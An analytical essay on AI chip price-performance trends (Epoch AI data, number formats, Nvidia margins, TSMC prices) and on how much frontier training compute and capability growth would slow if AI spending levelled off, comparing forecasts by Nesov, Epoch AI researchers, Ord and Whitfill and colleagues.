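An early check suggested that progress had slowed sharply. Grace (2017), for the research group AI Impacts, compared prices with the theoretical speeds of GPUs listed on Wikipedia and with results from the benchmark company Passmark. Computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years (1.78 times a year) over the previous couple of decades, but the recent data showed a rate of tenfold about every 12 years (1.21 times a year). Grace called the data a mess and the conclusion tentative.

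Later studies with more data found faster progress. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew 1.33-fold a year. That is much slower than the 1.9-fold a year implied by Huang's law, the claim by Nvidia's chief executive that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years.

The familiar figure of 1.4 times a year comes from a smaller group of 26 GPUs that researchers had used for machine learning, whose speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI didn't fully trust this result, because AI laboratories might have started buying better GPUs, and it considered 2.5 years the more reliable estimate of hardware progress. Its 2023 study again found faster growth for AI chips. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.1 years (1.39 times a year) across 33 of them, but the interval ran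 from 1.6 to 2.9 years, and the slow end is equivalent to growth of only 1.27 times a year.

All these Epoch AI figures measure peak speed in FP32. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which republishes Epoch AI's data, also uses FP32 speed. They therefore exclude the large gains from shorter number formats. On average, the chips in the 2023 study ran about eight times as fast in 16-bit mode with tensor cores as in FP32.

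The measured rate can depend on the number format. In a 2019 estimate by Bergal, cited by Epoch AI, speed per dollar doubled every 4.4 years in FP32 but every 1.8 years for a combined multiply-and-add operation in 16 bits. Epoch AI suspected that the faster rate was due to the small sample of nine data points. In its own sample of 91 GPUs with 16-bit speeds, the doubling time was 2.3 years, not significantly different from its FP32 result.

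Most of these studies use the price of a chip or graphics card alone. Epoch AI has also included the rest of the server by dividing the price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), which probably used this method, reported slower growth in price-performance than the chip studies.

### The figure of 1.49 times a year

Epoch AI's dashboard currently shows performance per dollar growing by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. This measure differs slightly from those in the older studies, which compare products on sale. Epoch AI divided the total performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. It then fitted a steady exponential to 12 quarters of data, which gave a 90 percent interval of 1.36 to 1.66.

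Growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while buyers mostly chose H100s. It then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Blackwell. Three years include only one such switch, so the average depends on where the period starts and ends. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or by a factor of 1.40 a year. The fitted line is steeper because most of the increase came in the later quarters.

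Part of the gain comes from a number format. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that is exactly twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16 gets the same score in both, so the method usually prevents a switch of format from looking like progress. Nvidia's GB300 is an exception, because its 4-bit speed is six times its 16-bit speed instead of four:

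| | Peak in BF16 × 16 bits | Peak in NVFP4 × 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 4e16 | 4e16 |
| GB300 | 4e16 | 6e16 |

Epoch AI seems to use the GB300's 4-bit score, the higher of the two. Epoch says the chip has about 200 times the performance of the P100, an Nvidia chip from 2016. The P100 performs 1.9e13 operations per second in FP16. The GB300's 4-bit score is 197 times that figure, and its 16-bit score is 132 times it.

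Fitting the same trend to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, but with the GB300 counted at its 16-bit speed, gives growth of 1.40 times a year instead of 1.49. Also leaving out Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, which Epoch AI prices at roughly their procurement cost, lowers growth to 1.30 times a year. Anyone who adds a separate gain for 4-bit training should start from 1.40 or less, because starting from 1.49 would count the GB300's extra speed twice.

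The longer comparison with the P100 gives a similar rate. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much in real terms as the P100 did at launch, and Epoch AI calculates that, even at that price, it is about 37 times as cost-effective. Measured by 16-bit speed, it is 24 times as cost-effective. That is an average gain of 1.41 times a year over a little more than nine years, which matches the pace of Moore's law, though it includes the one-time gain from the introduction of tensor cores.

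For a whole data center, the prices in *Slowdown After 2028* imply that BF16 computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.42 a year. Using Epoch AI's higher price per gigawatt for the Abilene data center lowers that factor to 1.26.

| What the estimate covers | Period | Number format | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and processors | years before 2017 | mixed | 1.21× |
| 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32 | 1.33× |
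| GPUs used for AI | 2006–2021 | FP32 | 1.40× |
| AI chips | 2010–2023 | FP32 | 1.39× |
| AI chips, weighted by sales | 2023–2025 | operations × bits | 1.49× |
| Same, with GB300 at its 16-bit speed | 2023–2025 | operations × bits | 1.40× |
| Whole data centers, H100 to Blackwell | 2024–2026 | BF16 | 1.26–1.42× |

The dashboard dates from November 2026, but its price-performance data end in 2025 and exclude Rubin and most of the rise in memory prices. On Nesov's later estimates, Rubin continues the trend only in shorter number formats. From GB200 to Rubin, computing speed per dollar of data center spending would fall by about a fifth in BF16. In FP8 it would rise 1.8-fold over two years, or 1.34-fold a year.

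### Where the gains come from

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that speed per unit of chip area grows by a factor of 1.35 a year when the number format is held constant. He attributed a factor of about 1.25 to denser transistors and 1.1 to Nvidia's chip designs, which get more operations out of each transistor.

Epoch AI's 2023 study roughly supports him. Each year, transistors per chip grew by a factor of 1.27 and FP32 speed per chip by 1.35, so better design raised speed per transistor by about 1.06, a little below his 1.1. Speed per dollar grew by 1.39 a year, and lower prices relative to speed account for the remaining factor of 1.03. In logarithms, more transistors account for nearly three-quarters of the improvement in price-performance, better design for about a fifth, and prices for less than a tenth. This split is approximate because the three trends cover somewhat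 different sets of chips. Given the uncertainty intervals for transistors and speed per chip, the yearly gain from design could be anything from nothing to a factor of about 1.13.

This breakdown is hard to reconcile with the claim that transistors stopped getting cheaper in 2011. If transistors made up the whole cost of a GPU and their price had stayed level, speed per dollar would have grown only as fast as speed per transistor, by a factor of about 1.06 a year, but it grew much faster. Either the cost estimates are too pessimistic for GPUs, or silicon is a small enough part of the price that its cost has had little effect on speed per dollar so far.

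Recent figures support the second explanation. The four largest US chip designers spent about $52 billion on logic, packaging and memory in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures. The main components came to roughly a quarter of the price, although the two totals don't cover exactly the same chips. The rest pays for research, testing, other parts and profit.

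Better transistors contributed less to the gain in speed per dollar from the H100 to the GB200 than they have to the long-run average gain. Epoch AI uses a price of $30,000 for an H100 in 2023, and its performance figures imply about $37,000 for a GB200. Speed per dollar doubled, but each die became only 1.25 times as fast. The remaining factor of 1.6 came from the price per die, which fell from $30,000 to less than $19,000. TSMC's wafers did not get cheaper in those years, since TechPowerUp reported that the price of a 4-nanometer wafer rose from $18,000 to about $20,000. Nvidia most likely accepted a smaller profit on each die, which it cannot keep doing indefinitely.

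Packaging lets designers add silicon after single dies have reached their maximum size. TSMC already mass-produces packages five times the area it can print at once, and is developing versions nine and 14 times that area, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC veut augmenter ses tarifs* (2026). This raises the speed of each GPU but doesn't make the silicon cheaper. Nesov expects it to save money elsewhere, because a data center needs fewer packages, racks and connections for the same speed. However, longer testing adds to costs. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

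Equipment other than chips can also hold back the total. In SemiAnalysis's breakdown, Nvidia's equipment accounts for $22 billion of a $50 billion data center, or 44 percent. The cost of buildings and power supply depends mostly on watts, and in FP32 the energy efficiency of AI chips doubled only every three years, or grew 1.26 times a year. If Nvidia's equipment improves 1.4 times a year and the other 56 percent of the cost improves only with energy efficiency, next year's cost for the same speed is

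**0.44 / 1.4 + 0.56 / 1.26 = 0.76**

of this year's, an improvement of 1.32 times. Recent chips have done better than that, at about 1.4 times a year, partly because they use shorter formats.

### How much could lower margins save?

Cutting Nvidia's profit is the most obvious way to make computing cheaper. Nesov bases an upper limit for the saving on the cost of a 100,000-H100 system, about $49,000 per chip: $33,800 for the server, $10,200 for networking and $5,000 for land, buildings, power and cooling. If 90 percent of the server's price were profit, a deliberately high figure, removing it would save about $30,000 per chip, or 62 percent of the total.

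A cut of 60 percent lets the same budget buy 1 / 0.4, or 2.5 times, as much computing. If a share *c* of the system's cost disappears, the saving is worth

**years saved = log(1 / (1 − *c*)) / log(1.4)**

at the usual growth in price-performance. For 60 percent, the result is 2.7 of the roughly 22 years in Nesov's example.

The saving is probably smaller. In the same comments, Nesov later put Nvidia's margin at about 25 percent of a data center's cost, and another commenter expected savings of 30 to 60 percent. The commenter who broke down the gains expected a one-time fourfold gain from Nvidia's falling margin, but if Nvidia's equipment cost a quarter as much, the whole data center in SemiAnalysis's breakdown would be only 33 percent cheaper.

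| Cut in system cost | Computing for the same money | Years saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33× | 0.9 |
| 33% | 1.5× | 1.2 |
| 60% | 2.5× | 2.7 |

Google and Amazon already avoid much of this margin by designing their own chips. By Epoch AI's measure, Google's TPU v6e provides 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB200, and Amazon's Trainium2 provides 2.5 times as much. But these figures compare the purchase price of Nvidia's chips with what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners. A developer that rents a TPU also pays for Google's profit. Google and Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs directly to other companies, but the data don't include those sales.

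If a developer could get chips at the TPU's price-performance and all its other costs stayed the same, the chips would fall from 44 percent of the $50 billion data center's cost to 13 percent. A dollar would then buy about 1.4 times as much computing overall, which equals about one year of ordinary progress. Google already has much of this advantage, so it has less to gain.

Competition had not forced large price cuts by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the price of an H100 fell only 13 percent, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, although by then a GB200 offered about 1.75 times as much performance per dollar. The TPU v6e and Trainium2 together accounted for only about 5 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2025. That figure understates the share of all custom chips, because Epoch AI groups Google's other TPUs with chips from AMD and Chinese companies.

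### Chip and rental prices in 2026

TSMC plans to charge more in 2027. *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (TrendForce, 2026) cites a report in the newspaper Nikkei that basic increases will range from 5 to 10 percent, with extra charges for high-performance computing. Customers that want more than their original allocation could pay up to 25 percent more for some orders. Le Comptoir du Hardware reports a smaller increase for wafers, 3 to 6 percent from January. TSMC may also raise the price of its CoWoS packaging by as much as 20 percent, but the company had not confirmed this in October.

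According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC will also charge up to 10 percent more for some older processes, including the 28-nanometer generation, which once had the cheapest transistors.

These increases would barely affect the cost of a training system. If an AI chip's inputs all cost 20 percent more and Nvidia passed on the full increase, the chip would cost about 5 percent more and the data center 2 to 3 percent more. With price-performance improving 1.4 times a year, that would delay progress by about a month. TSMC said it would avoid price increases like the four- to fivefold ones in memory. By the earlier estimate, another doubling of memory prices would add about 15 percent to the cost of a Rubin site, equivalent to a delay of five months.

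The higher price of each new generation of wafers matters more over time. TechPowerUp put a 3-nanometer wafer at $20,000 or more. TSMC reportedly planned to charge $30,000 for a 2-nanometer wafer and $45,000 for one made with its successor, A16, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*. Each step raises the price by about half, so a wafer has to hold 1.5 times as many working transistors to keep the cost per transistor level. At the commenter's density growth of 1.25 times a year, that takes 1.8 years. If density grows only 1.15 times a year, it takes nearly three years, and a new generation every two years would make transistors more expensive.

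Many developers rent their computing, so purchase prices also don't show what they pay. At Epoch AI's average cost of $8.5 million a year per megawatt, the owner of an H100 that is rented all the time has to charge about $1.26 an hour to break even, and the owner of a GB200 $1.94. Per 1e15 FLOP/s in BF16, the GB200's break-even price is $0.78 an hour. If GB200s were plentiful, the owner of an H100 would have to charge almost 40 percent less than the break-even price to compete.

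When chips are scarce, owners can charge renters more, as Anthropic found with its short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026. A renter in that position gets little benefit from improvements in purchase prices until supply catches up.

### Why the trend might continue

People have often underestimated hardware progress. The slowdown that Grace tentatively reported did not last. Around the release of GPT-4, Asterisk calculated that training compute could grow no more than 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040 if memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read and write data, became the limit. Memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years, while operations per second had grown 90,000-fold. But within two years, Grok 3 had used about 20 times as much compute as GPT-4. Developers could increase total bandwidth by using more chips, because each chip has its own memory.

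The physical limits on transistors are harder to get around, but chips have not reached them yet. The same article cites an estimate that heat will make silicon transistors switch at random once their gates, the parts that control the current, shrink to 4 or 5 nanometers, which was expected by 2030. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's planning group, expected printing circuits with light to reach its limit around 2029. Stacking transistors in layers could raise density further without shrinking them, but each wafer would need more processing steps, so stacking might improve speed per chip more than speed per dollar.

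Nesov is wary of removing "one-time" gains from the forecast. He suspects that much of Moore's law consists of such gains, and that people call them one-time only because they notice different ones at different moments. This is a good reason not to predict that progress will stop just because the next improvement is unknown, but a weaker reason to expect improvement of exactly 1.4 times a year, since that average already includes past one-time gains.

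The commenter who broke down the gains forecasts improvement of about 1.4 times a year until 2045, assuming no human-level AI by then. He expects speed per unit of chip area to grow 1.25 times a year and chip area per dollar 1.1 times. The growth in area per dollar combines 5 percent a year from cheaper manufacturing with the fourfold gain from lower Nvidia margins, which is worth about 7 percent a year over 20 years. But if lower margins make the whole data center only 1.5 times as cost-effective, they add just 2 percent a year. His forecast then falls to 1.34 times a year, and to 1.31 once the margin gain is used up. It also depends on manufacturing costs falling, while TSMC is raising its prices.

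### Does chip progress depend on chip spending?

The commenter who pointed out that chip sales pay for chip research raised a more serious objection. He thought that if better chips require ever more research, hardware gains might drop to nearly zero once spending on chips stopped rising.

If research spending stopped growing, the gains would more plausibly slow than end. In many industries, costs follow an experience curve, falling by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. Suppose chip sales level off at a rate that would match all past sales in two years. Total sales would then take two years to double, four more to double again and eight more to double a third time, so prices would keep falling, but more and more slowly.

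If current spending were the main driver, price-performance should have improved faster during the boom. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI. But price-performance grew by a factor of about 1.40 a year, measuring the GB300 by its 16-bit speed, which is almost the same as the long-run rate for AI chips. Nesov similarly argues that if experience was not clearly a major factor before, it need not become one later.

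But new chip technology takes many years to develop, so the research that the boom paid for may not reach products until the 2030s. Nesov thinks this could keep price-performance growing for a while even if spending levels off. Some progress may also not have shown up in prices, because chipmakers can keep the savings from cheaper production as profit while demand exceeds supply.

The objection applies more directly to chip design than to manufacturing. Nvidia's research on AI chips depends heavily on AI spending, but better design accounted for only about a fifth of the long-run gain. Most of the gain came from density, and makers of phones and PCs also help pay for the research that increases it. AI chips took only about 12 percent of leading-edge wafers in 2025, so if AI spending had levelled off that year, most of the demand for new manufacturing processes would have remained.

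By 2030 this protection may be much weaker. If AI chips take half or more of the most advanced wafers by 2028, as they would at current growth rates, TSMC will depend on AI customers for much of the funding for its next processes. If AI spending then leveled off, TSMC's advanced business would lose most of its growth just as each new generation becomes more expensive to develop.

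## How much slower would training compute grow if spending levelled off?

If developers stopped raising their spending on the largest training system, its compute would grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 3.55. A tenfold increase would take nearly seven years instead of just under two, or almost four times as long. If spending kept rising by 10 percent a year, it would take about three times as long. Nesov's newer projection, from 2026, puts the slowdown later, with growth staying fast through the models of 2029 and then dropping to a factor of about 1.7 a year.

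### The calculation

With utilization and run length held constant, compute grows each year by the growth in spending, *s*, times the growth in price-performance, *p*. Compared with the boom, it slows by a factor of

**log(3.55) / (log(*s*) + log(*p*))**

If spending levels off, *s* is 1 and its logarithm is zero. With *p* at 1.4, growth then slows by a factor of 3.8. *Slowdown After 2028* gives this factor as 3.7.

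Nesov's date of 2050 comes from the same calculation. The 2022 system used for GPT-4 had a peak speed of 7.2e18 FLOP/s, and he projected 1.5e22 for the $140 billion system in 2028, an increase of about 2,000 times. If compute grew 1.4 times a year after 2028, another 2,000-fold increase would take log(2,000) / log(1.4), or 22.6 years. Compute would grow only 7.5-fold in the first six of those years.

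How much growth would slow also depends on how fast compute was growing before. On current plans, Meta's Hyperion site will in January 2028 have about 500 times the speed of GPT-4's system, not 2,000 times. That is growth of roughly 3 times a year, and if spending then levelled off, growth would slow by a factor of 3.3. Measured from Epoch AI's rate of 5 times a year, it would slow by a factor of 4.8, partly because that rate includes growth from longer training runs.

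### If spending keeps rising slowly

The commenter who estimated compute from the supply of chips predicted a smaller slowdown. For the next three years, he expected speed per unit of chip area to grow 1.35 times a year, production of AI chips 1.65 times, and the share of chips in one training run 1.5 times. Together these give 3.3 times a year, close to Nesov's 3.55. The share cannot rise forever, so his long-run estimate includes only growth in production (1.3) and hardware (1.2), which gives 1.56 times a year, a slowdown of 2.8 times.

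Nesov doubted that the world's chip supply determines what one company can spend. The number of chips a company has and the world total seemed unrelated to him, unless the company's share became very large or very small. But his own long-run guess, in which spending grows 1.1 times a year, gives almost the same rate. Training compute would grow about 1.55 times a year, so the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years and end around 2045.

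This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because both writers chose their rates in the same conversation. The commenter also said that production and hardware could easily each grow by a factor of only 1.2 a year. Compute would then grow by a factor of 1.44 a year, almost as slowly as in Nesov's original calculation.

The table shows how many years a 2,000-fold increase would take, with the slowdown from 3.55 times a year in brackets:

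| Yearly growth in spending | Price-performance 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 (6.9×) | 29 (4.8×) | 23 (3.8×) | 19 (3.1×) |
| 1.1× | 27 (4.6×) | 21 (3.5×) | 18 (2.9×) | 15 (2.5×) |
| 1.2× | 21 (3.5×) | 17 (2.8×) | 15 (2.4×) | 13 (2.2×) |
| 1.5× | 13 (2.2×) | 11 (1.9×) | 10 (1.7×) | 9 (1.6×) |

Price-performance in a fixed number format has grown roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times a year, so the two middle columns are the most relevant. With flat spending, the times in those columns differ by six years. Spending growth of 10 percent a year shortens them by five to eight years. Spending would have to grow by nearly 50 percent a year to keep the slowdown below a factor of two.

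One-time changes shift when training compute reaches a given level without changing its growth rate. If compute grew 1.4 times a year, a crash that halved the budget would set it back by two years. Lengthening training runs from 3.5 months to the 8.6 months that Epoch AI considers economical would move it ahead by 2.7 years, and switching from FP8 to NVFP4 would add another 10 to 20 months to that gain.

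Nesov thought a crash followed by a recovery was more likely than smooth growth, but both could lead to the same training compute in 2045. The size of a training run depends on budgets and prices at the time, not ten years earlier. After a crash, though, developers would have much less compute during the 2030s, including for research.

### Nesov's projection for 2026 to 2031

In 2026 Nesov replaced the sudden stop with a year-by-year estimate. He started from the computing power that a leading AI company would control, and assumed that it could use a quarter to a third of this to pretrain its next model. All totals are in FP8, for three months at 40 percent utilization:

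| Models of | Company's capacity a year earlier | Used for pretraining | Chips | FLOP | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1–2 GW | 0.3 GW | H100 or Trainium 2 Ultra | 1.3e27 | |
| 2027 | 3–4 GW | 1 GW | Blackwell or Trainium 2 Ultra | 6e27 | 4.6× |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | Blackwell | 2e28 | 3.3× |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | Rubin | 8e28 | 4× |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | Rubin | 1e29 | 1.3× |
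| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | Feynman (Rubin's successor) | 2.2e29 | 2.2× |

Training compute grows 62-fold from 2026 to 2029, or 3.9 times a year, but only 2.75-fold from 2029 to 2031, or 1.7 times a year. Growth in 2030 alone understates the trend, because Nesov expects companies to use their first Feynman chips to serve customers while still training on older Rubin chips.

This slowdown is later and more gradual than the one in Nesov's 2025 post, where growth fell to 1.4 times a year as soon as spending stopped rising. But part of the delay comes from the number format, because Rubin is unusually fast in FP8. If he had counted in BF16, the fourfold increase in 2029 would be only about 1.9-fold, and growth would slow a year earlier.

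The projection also does not describe levelled-off spending. At Epoch AI's average cost, 40 gigawatts would cost a company about $340 billion a year, four times Anthropic's run rate in October 2026. Nesov based the capacity figures for 2028 to 2030 on SemiAnalysis's estimate of global AI computing, not on what any company can be sure of earning. If revenue were lower than expected, growth in training compute would slow sooner and by more.

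His guess about Feynman, by contrast, lowers the estimate. He assumes that a gigawatt of Feynman chips is only 1.24 times as fast as a gigawatt of Rubin chips, which came out two years earlier. If energy efficiency instead improved by its usual factor of 1.4 a year, the 2031 model would use about 3.5e29 FLOP, and training compute would grow 2.1 times a year after 2029.

### Forecasts of faster growth

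According to Epoch AI's dashboard, current trends, including growth in training compute of 5 times a year, "appear set to continue through 2030".

Training compute is very unlikely to keep growing fivefold a year through the end of 2030. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, Grok 4, took about 5e26 FLOP in 2025. At that rate, the largest run would reach about 3.5e30 FLOP at the end of 2030. Based on Nesov's figures for Feynman chips, a run of that size would need about 175 gigawatts if it lasted three months, or nearly 60 if it lasted nine. Epoch AI expects all US AI data centers together to need 20 to 30 gigawatts in late 2027.

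Epoch AI's researchers have given lower figures elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models in 2025, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. In a podcast recorded the same year, Sevilla and Edelman, Epoch AI's director and its head of data, expected a training run of 1e29 FLOP by the end of the decade. They called that a thousand times the compute of current runs, but it is only 200 times Grok 4's.

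| Forecast | Largest run around 2030 | Growth per year since Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year continues | 3.5e30 FLOP | 5× |
| *AI in 2030* | 5e29 FLOP | 3.5× |
| Sevilla and Edelman | 1e29 FLOP | 2.6× |
| Nesov, 2026 | 1e29 FLOP (FP8) | about 2.6× |

Nesov and the two Epoch AI researchers therefore expect about the same amount of compute in 2030, although he stresses the slowdown and they stress how much AI will be able to do. Edelman thought growth had probably already fallen below 5 times a year, because runs could not get much longer and large data centers take years to build. Without longer runs, she expected growth of 2.5 to 3 times a year. She thought the change would take another year to become visible, since a model comes out well after its training starts. She also thought developers could keep up the old pace for a couple of years by training on whole clusters instead of parts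 of them.

OpenAI's plans for its total power capacity also suggest a mild slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the company had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with 3-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. Computing power would grow faster than capacity in gigawatts, because each generation of chips does more per watt.

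Forecasts differ most after 2030. Sevilla suggested that models in 2034 might use 100 times as much compute as those in 2030, which means growth of 3.2 times a year. If spending levelled off and price-performance grew 1.4 times a year, compute would grow less than fourfold over the same four years. Sevilla's figure assumes that AI automates more and more work and that the proceeds pay for more computing. Edelman's rule of thumb is that investors will put in about ten times what AI earns in a year, so spending would level off only if revenue did. Both also took seriously the possibility that growth would slow radically after 2030, and one of them said that their forecasting method breaks down by 2040.

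Toby Ord expects capability gains to slow earlier, which can happen even if compute keeps growing. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought companies could still increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. After those increases, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as total training compute.

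Pauses in training for safety reasons are a separate cause of slowing, and none of these forecasts includes them.

### What slower compute growth does to AI forecasts

Suppose a model gains some important ability at an unknown amount of compute, and that this threshold is equally likely to fall within any tenfold increase. If compute grows 3.55 times a year, developers cover 55 percent of a tenfold increase each year, measured on a logarithmic scale. If it grows 1.4 times a year, they cover 15 percent, so the chance of crossing the threshold in a given year falls to roughly a quarter of what it was.

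Nesov's probabilities roughly fit this pattern. In an earlier comment, he gave a 30 percent chance that the roughly hundredfold increase remaining until 2030 would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work), and perhaps another 50 percent to a thousandfold increase between 2030 and 2045. Each tenfold increase therefore adds 15 to 17 percentage points in both periods, but the probability added per year falls from about 6 points before 2030 to about 3 points after.

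*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a more detailed forecast using the time horizon, a measure developed by the AI testing organisation METR. A model has a 50 percent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

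Their model starts from "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A longer time horizon takes more effective compute. Better methods come from experiments, which also use compute, and new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. If compute for experiments and for training grows at the same steady rate, the logarithmic growth rates obey

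**growth of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *r*) × growth of compute**

Here *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1 percent, and *r* is the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *r* at OpenAI. Growth in compute thus raises effective compute directly, through training, and almost as much again by helping researchers find better methods. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. With Nesov's slowdown, the doubling time would rise from seven months to about 26.

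The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030 and assumes that compute then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. Compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. A model with a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. The dates extrapolate a trend measured up to 2025, so the delays are more informative than the dates themselves.

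Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which includes models of different sizes trained by the same method. Within these families, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizon with compute, or 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training text. But most of the horizons were inferred from other tests, and the gains flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. If that flattening is real, larger models gain less from each increase in compute, and the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability grows from two years to seven.

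The forecast depends less on how much researchers matter. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6 times a year. If that continued and researchers mattered as well as compute, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. By the same formula, Nesov's slowdown would divide horizon growth by about 2.6 instead of 3.8. But a company with flat spending on chips probably couldn't keep expanding its staff at that rate.

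METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), describes a smaller effect. It predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and that companies will partly compensate by investing more in better methods.

### The delay before progress slows

Capability would keep improving quickly for a while after compute growth slowed. Developers need time to learn how to run much larger training jobs, and researchers would still have good ideas to test on existing computers. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until about 2031 or 2032. He guessed, with low confidence, that even if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of improvement in methods would take two or three years to halve.

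The model by Whitfill and colleagues can produce a similar delay, although they leave it out of their forecast. They note that research adjusts to a change in compute growth with a half-life of months, because compute is growing so quickly. In their equations, the half-life is inversely proportional to the exponential growth rate of compute. If the half-life is six months when compute grows 3.55 times a year, it would be nearly two years when compute grows 1.4 times a year.

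Slower growth in training compute would therefore be hard to see in test scores at first. Someone who looked only at scores in 2030 might conclude that compute no longer mattered.

### Could better methods make up the difference?

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* argues that progress would stay fast even if investment stopped growing faster than the economy. It estimates that better methods multiply effective compute by about 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4, so effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years. On these figures, growth in effective compute would be only 1.6 times slower, because better methods already contribute nearly half of it.

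But if progress in methods itself depends on compute, it will slow as well. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes this point about experiments: with less growth in compute, companies can run fewer of them or only smaller ones, and new methods become harder to find. The next table compares three assumptions about methods, with compute growing 3.55 times a year during the boom and 1.4 times after it:

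| Progress in methods | Effective compute, boom | Effective compute, after | Time to grow tenfold, after | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year throughout | 10.7× a year | 4.2× a year | 1.6 years | 1.6× |
| 1.3× a year throughout | 4.6× | 1.8× | 3.8 years | 2.6× |
| Slows with compute (*r* = 0.95) | 11.8× | 1.9× | 3.5 years | 3.8× |

The middle row uses a figure from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), whose author says they have no experience of training language models. The post estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer design that nearly all language models use, add up to less than a factor of ten, or about 30 percent a year. It attributes much of the remaining progress to better training data and to making software run well on particular chips. Gains from better-running software are limited because chip utilization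 cannot exceed 100 percent.

The same post questions how researchers measure algorithmic progress. The advantage of Transformers over the older LSTM networks grows with model size. If developers switched to Transformers once and then only made them larger, a common way of measuring progress would still show algorithms improving every year. That part of the measured progress would slow if compute growth slowed.

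The falling cost of matching GPT-2 gives a rough check on the table. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later a hobby-scale program called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The post's guess is that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from better-tuned software and 8 from better data. Without hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or about 1.9 times a year. This lies between the first two rows of the table, but progress may differ at the frontier.

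Estimates of progress in methods at the frontier are too uncertain to settle the matter. Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate is 3.5 times a year, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 37.

### Reinforcement learning and the supply of text

Reinforcement learning has already partly made up for slow growth in pretraining. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year.

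Whether reinforcement learning can keep improving models depends on whether it creates new abilities or mainly makes existing ones more reliable. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when both had only a few attempts, but the original models solved more when both had enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test. This suggests that the training had made good answers more frequent without adding many new ones. Nesov wrote this in 2025, when such training was still small in scale, and expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028. Ord objects that reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so test scores may overstate how widely models have improved.

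Developers face a shortage of pretraining text even before compute growth slows. The largest models now activate only some of their parameters for each token, which saves compute but requires more training text. In 2025 Nesov calculated that a very sparse model trained with 5e28 FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens. His later projection assumes that a developer has about 200 trillion unique tokens, roughly half of them text. Models would ideally use 4.5 times that amount in 2028 and 15 times in 2031.

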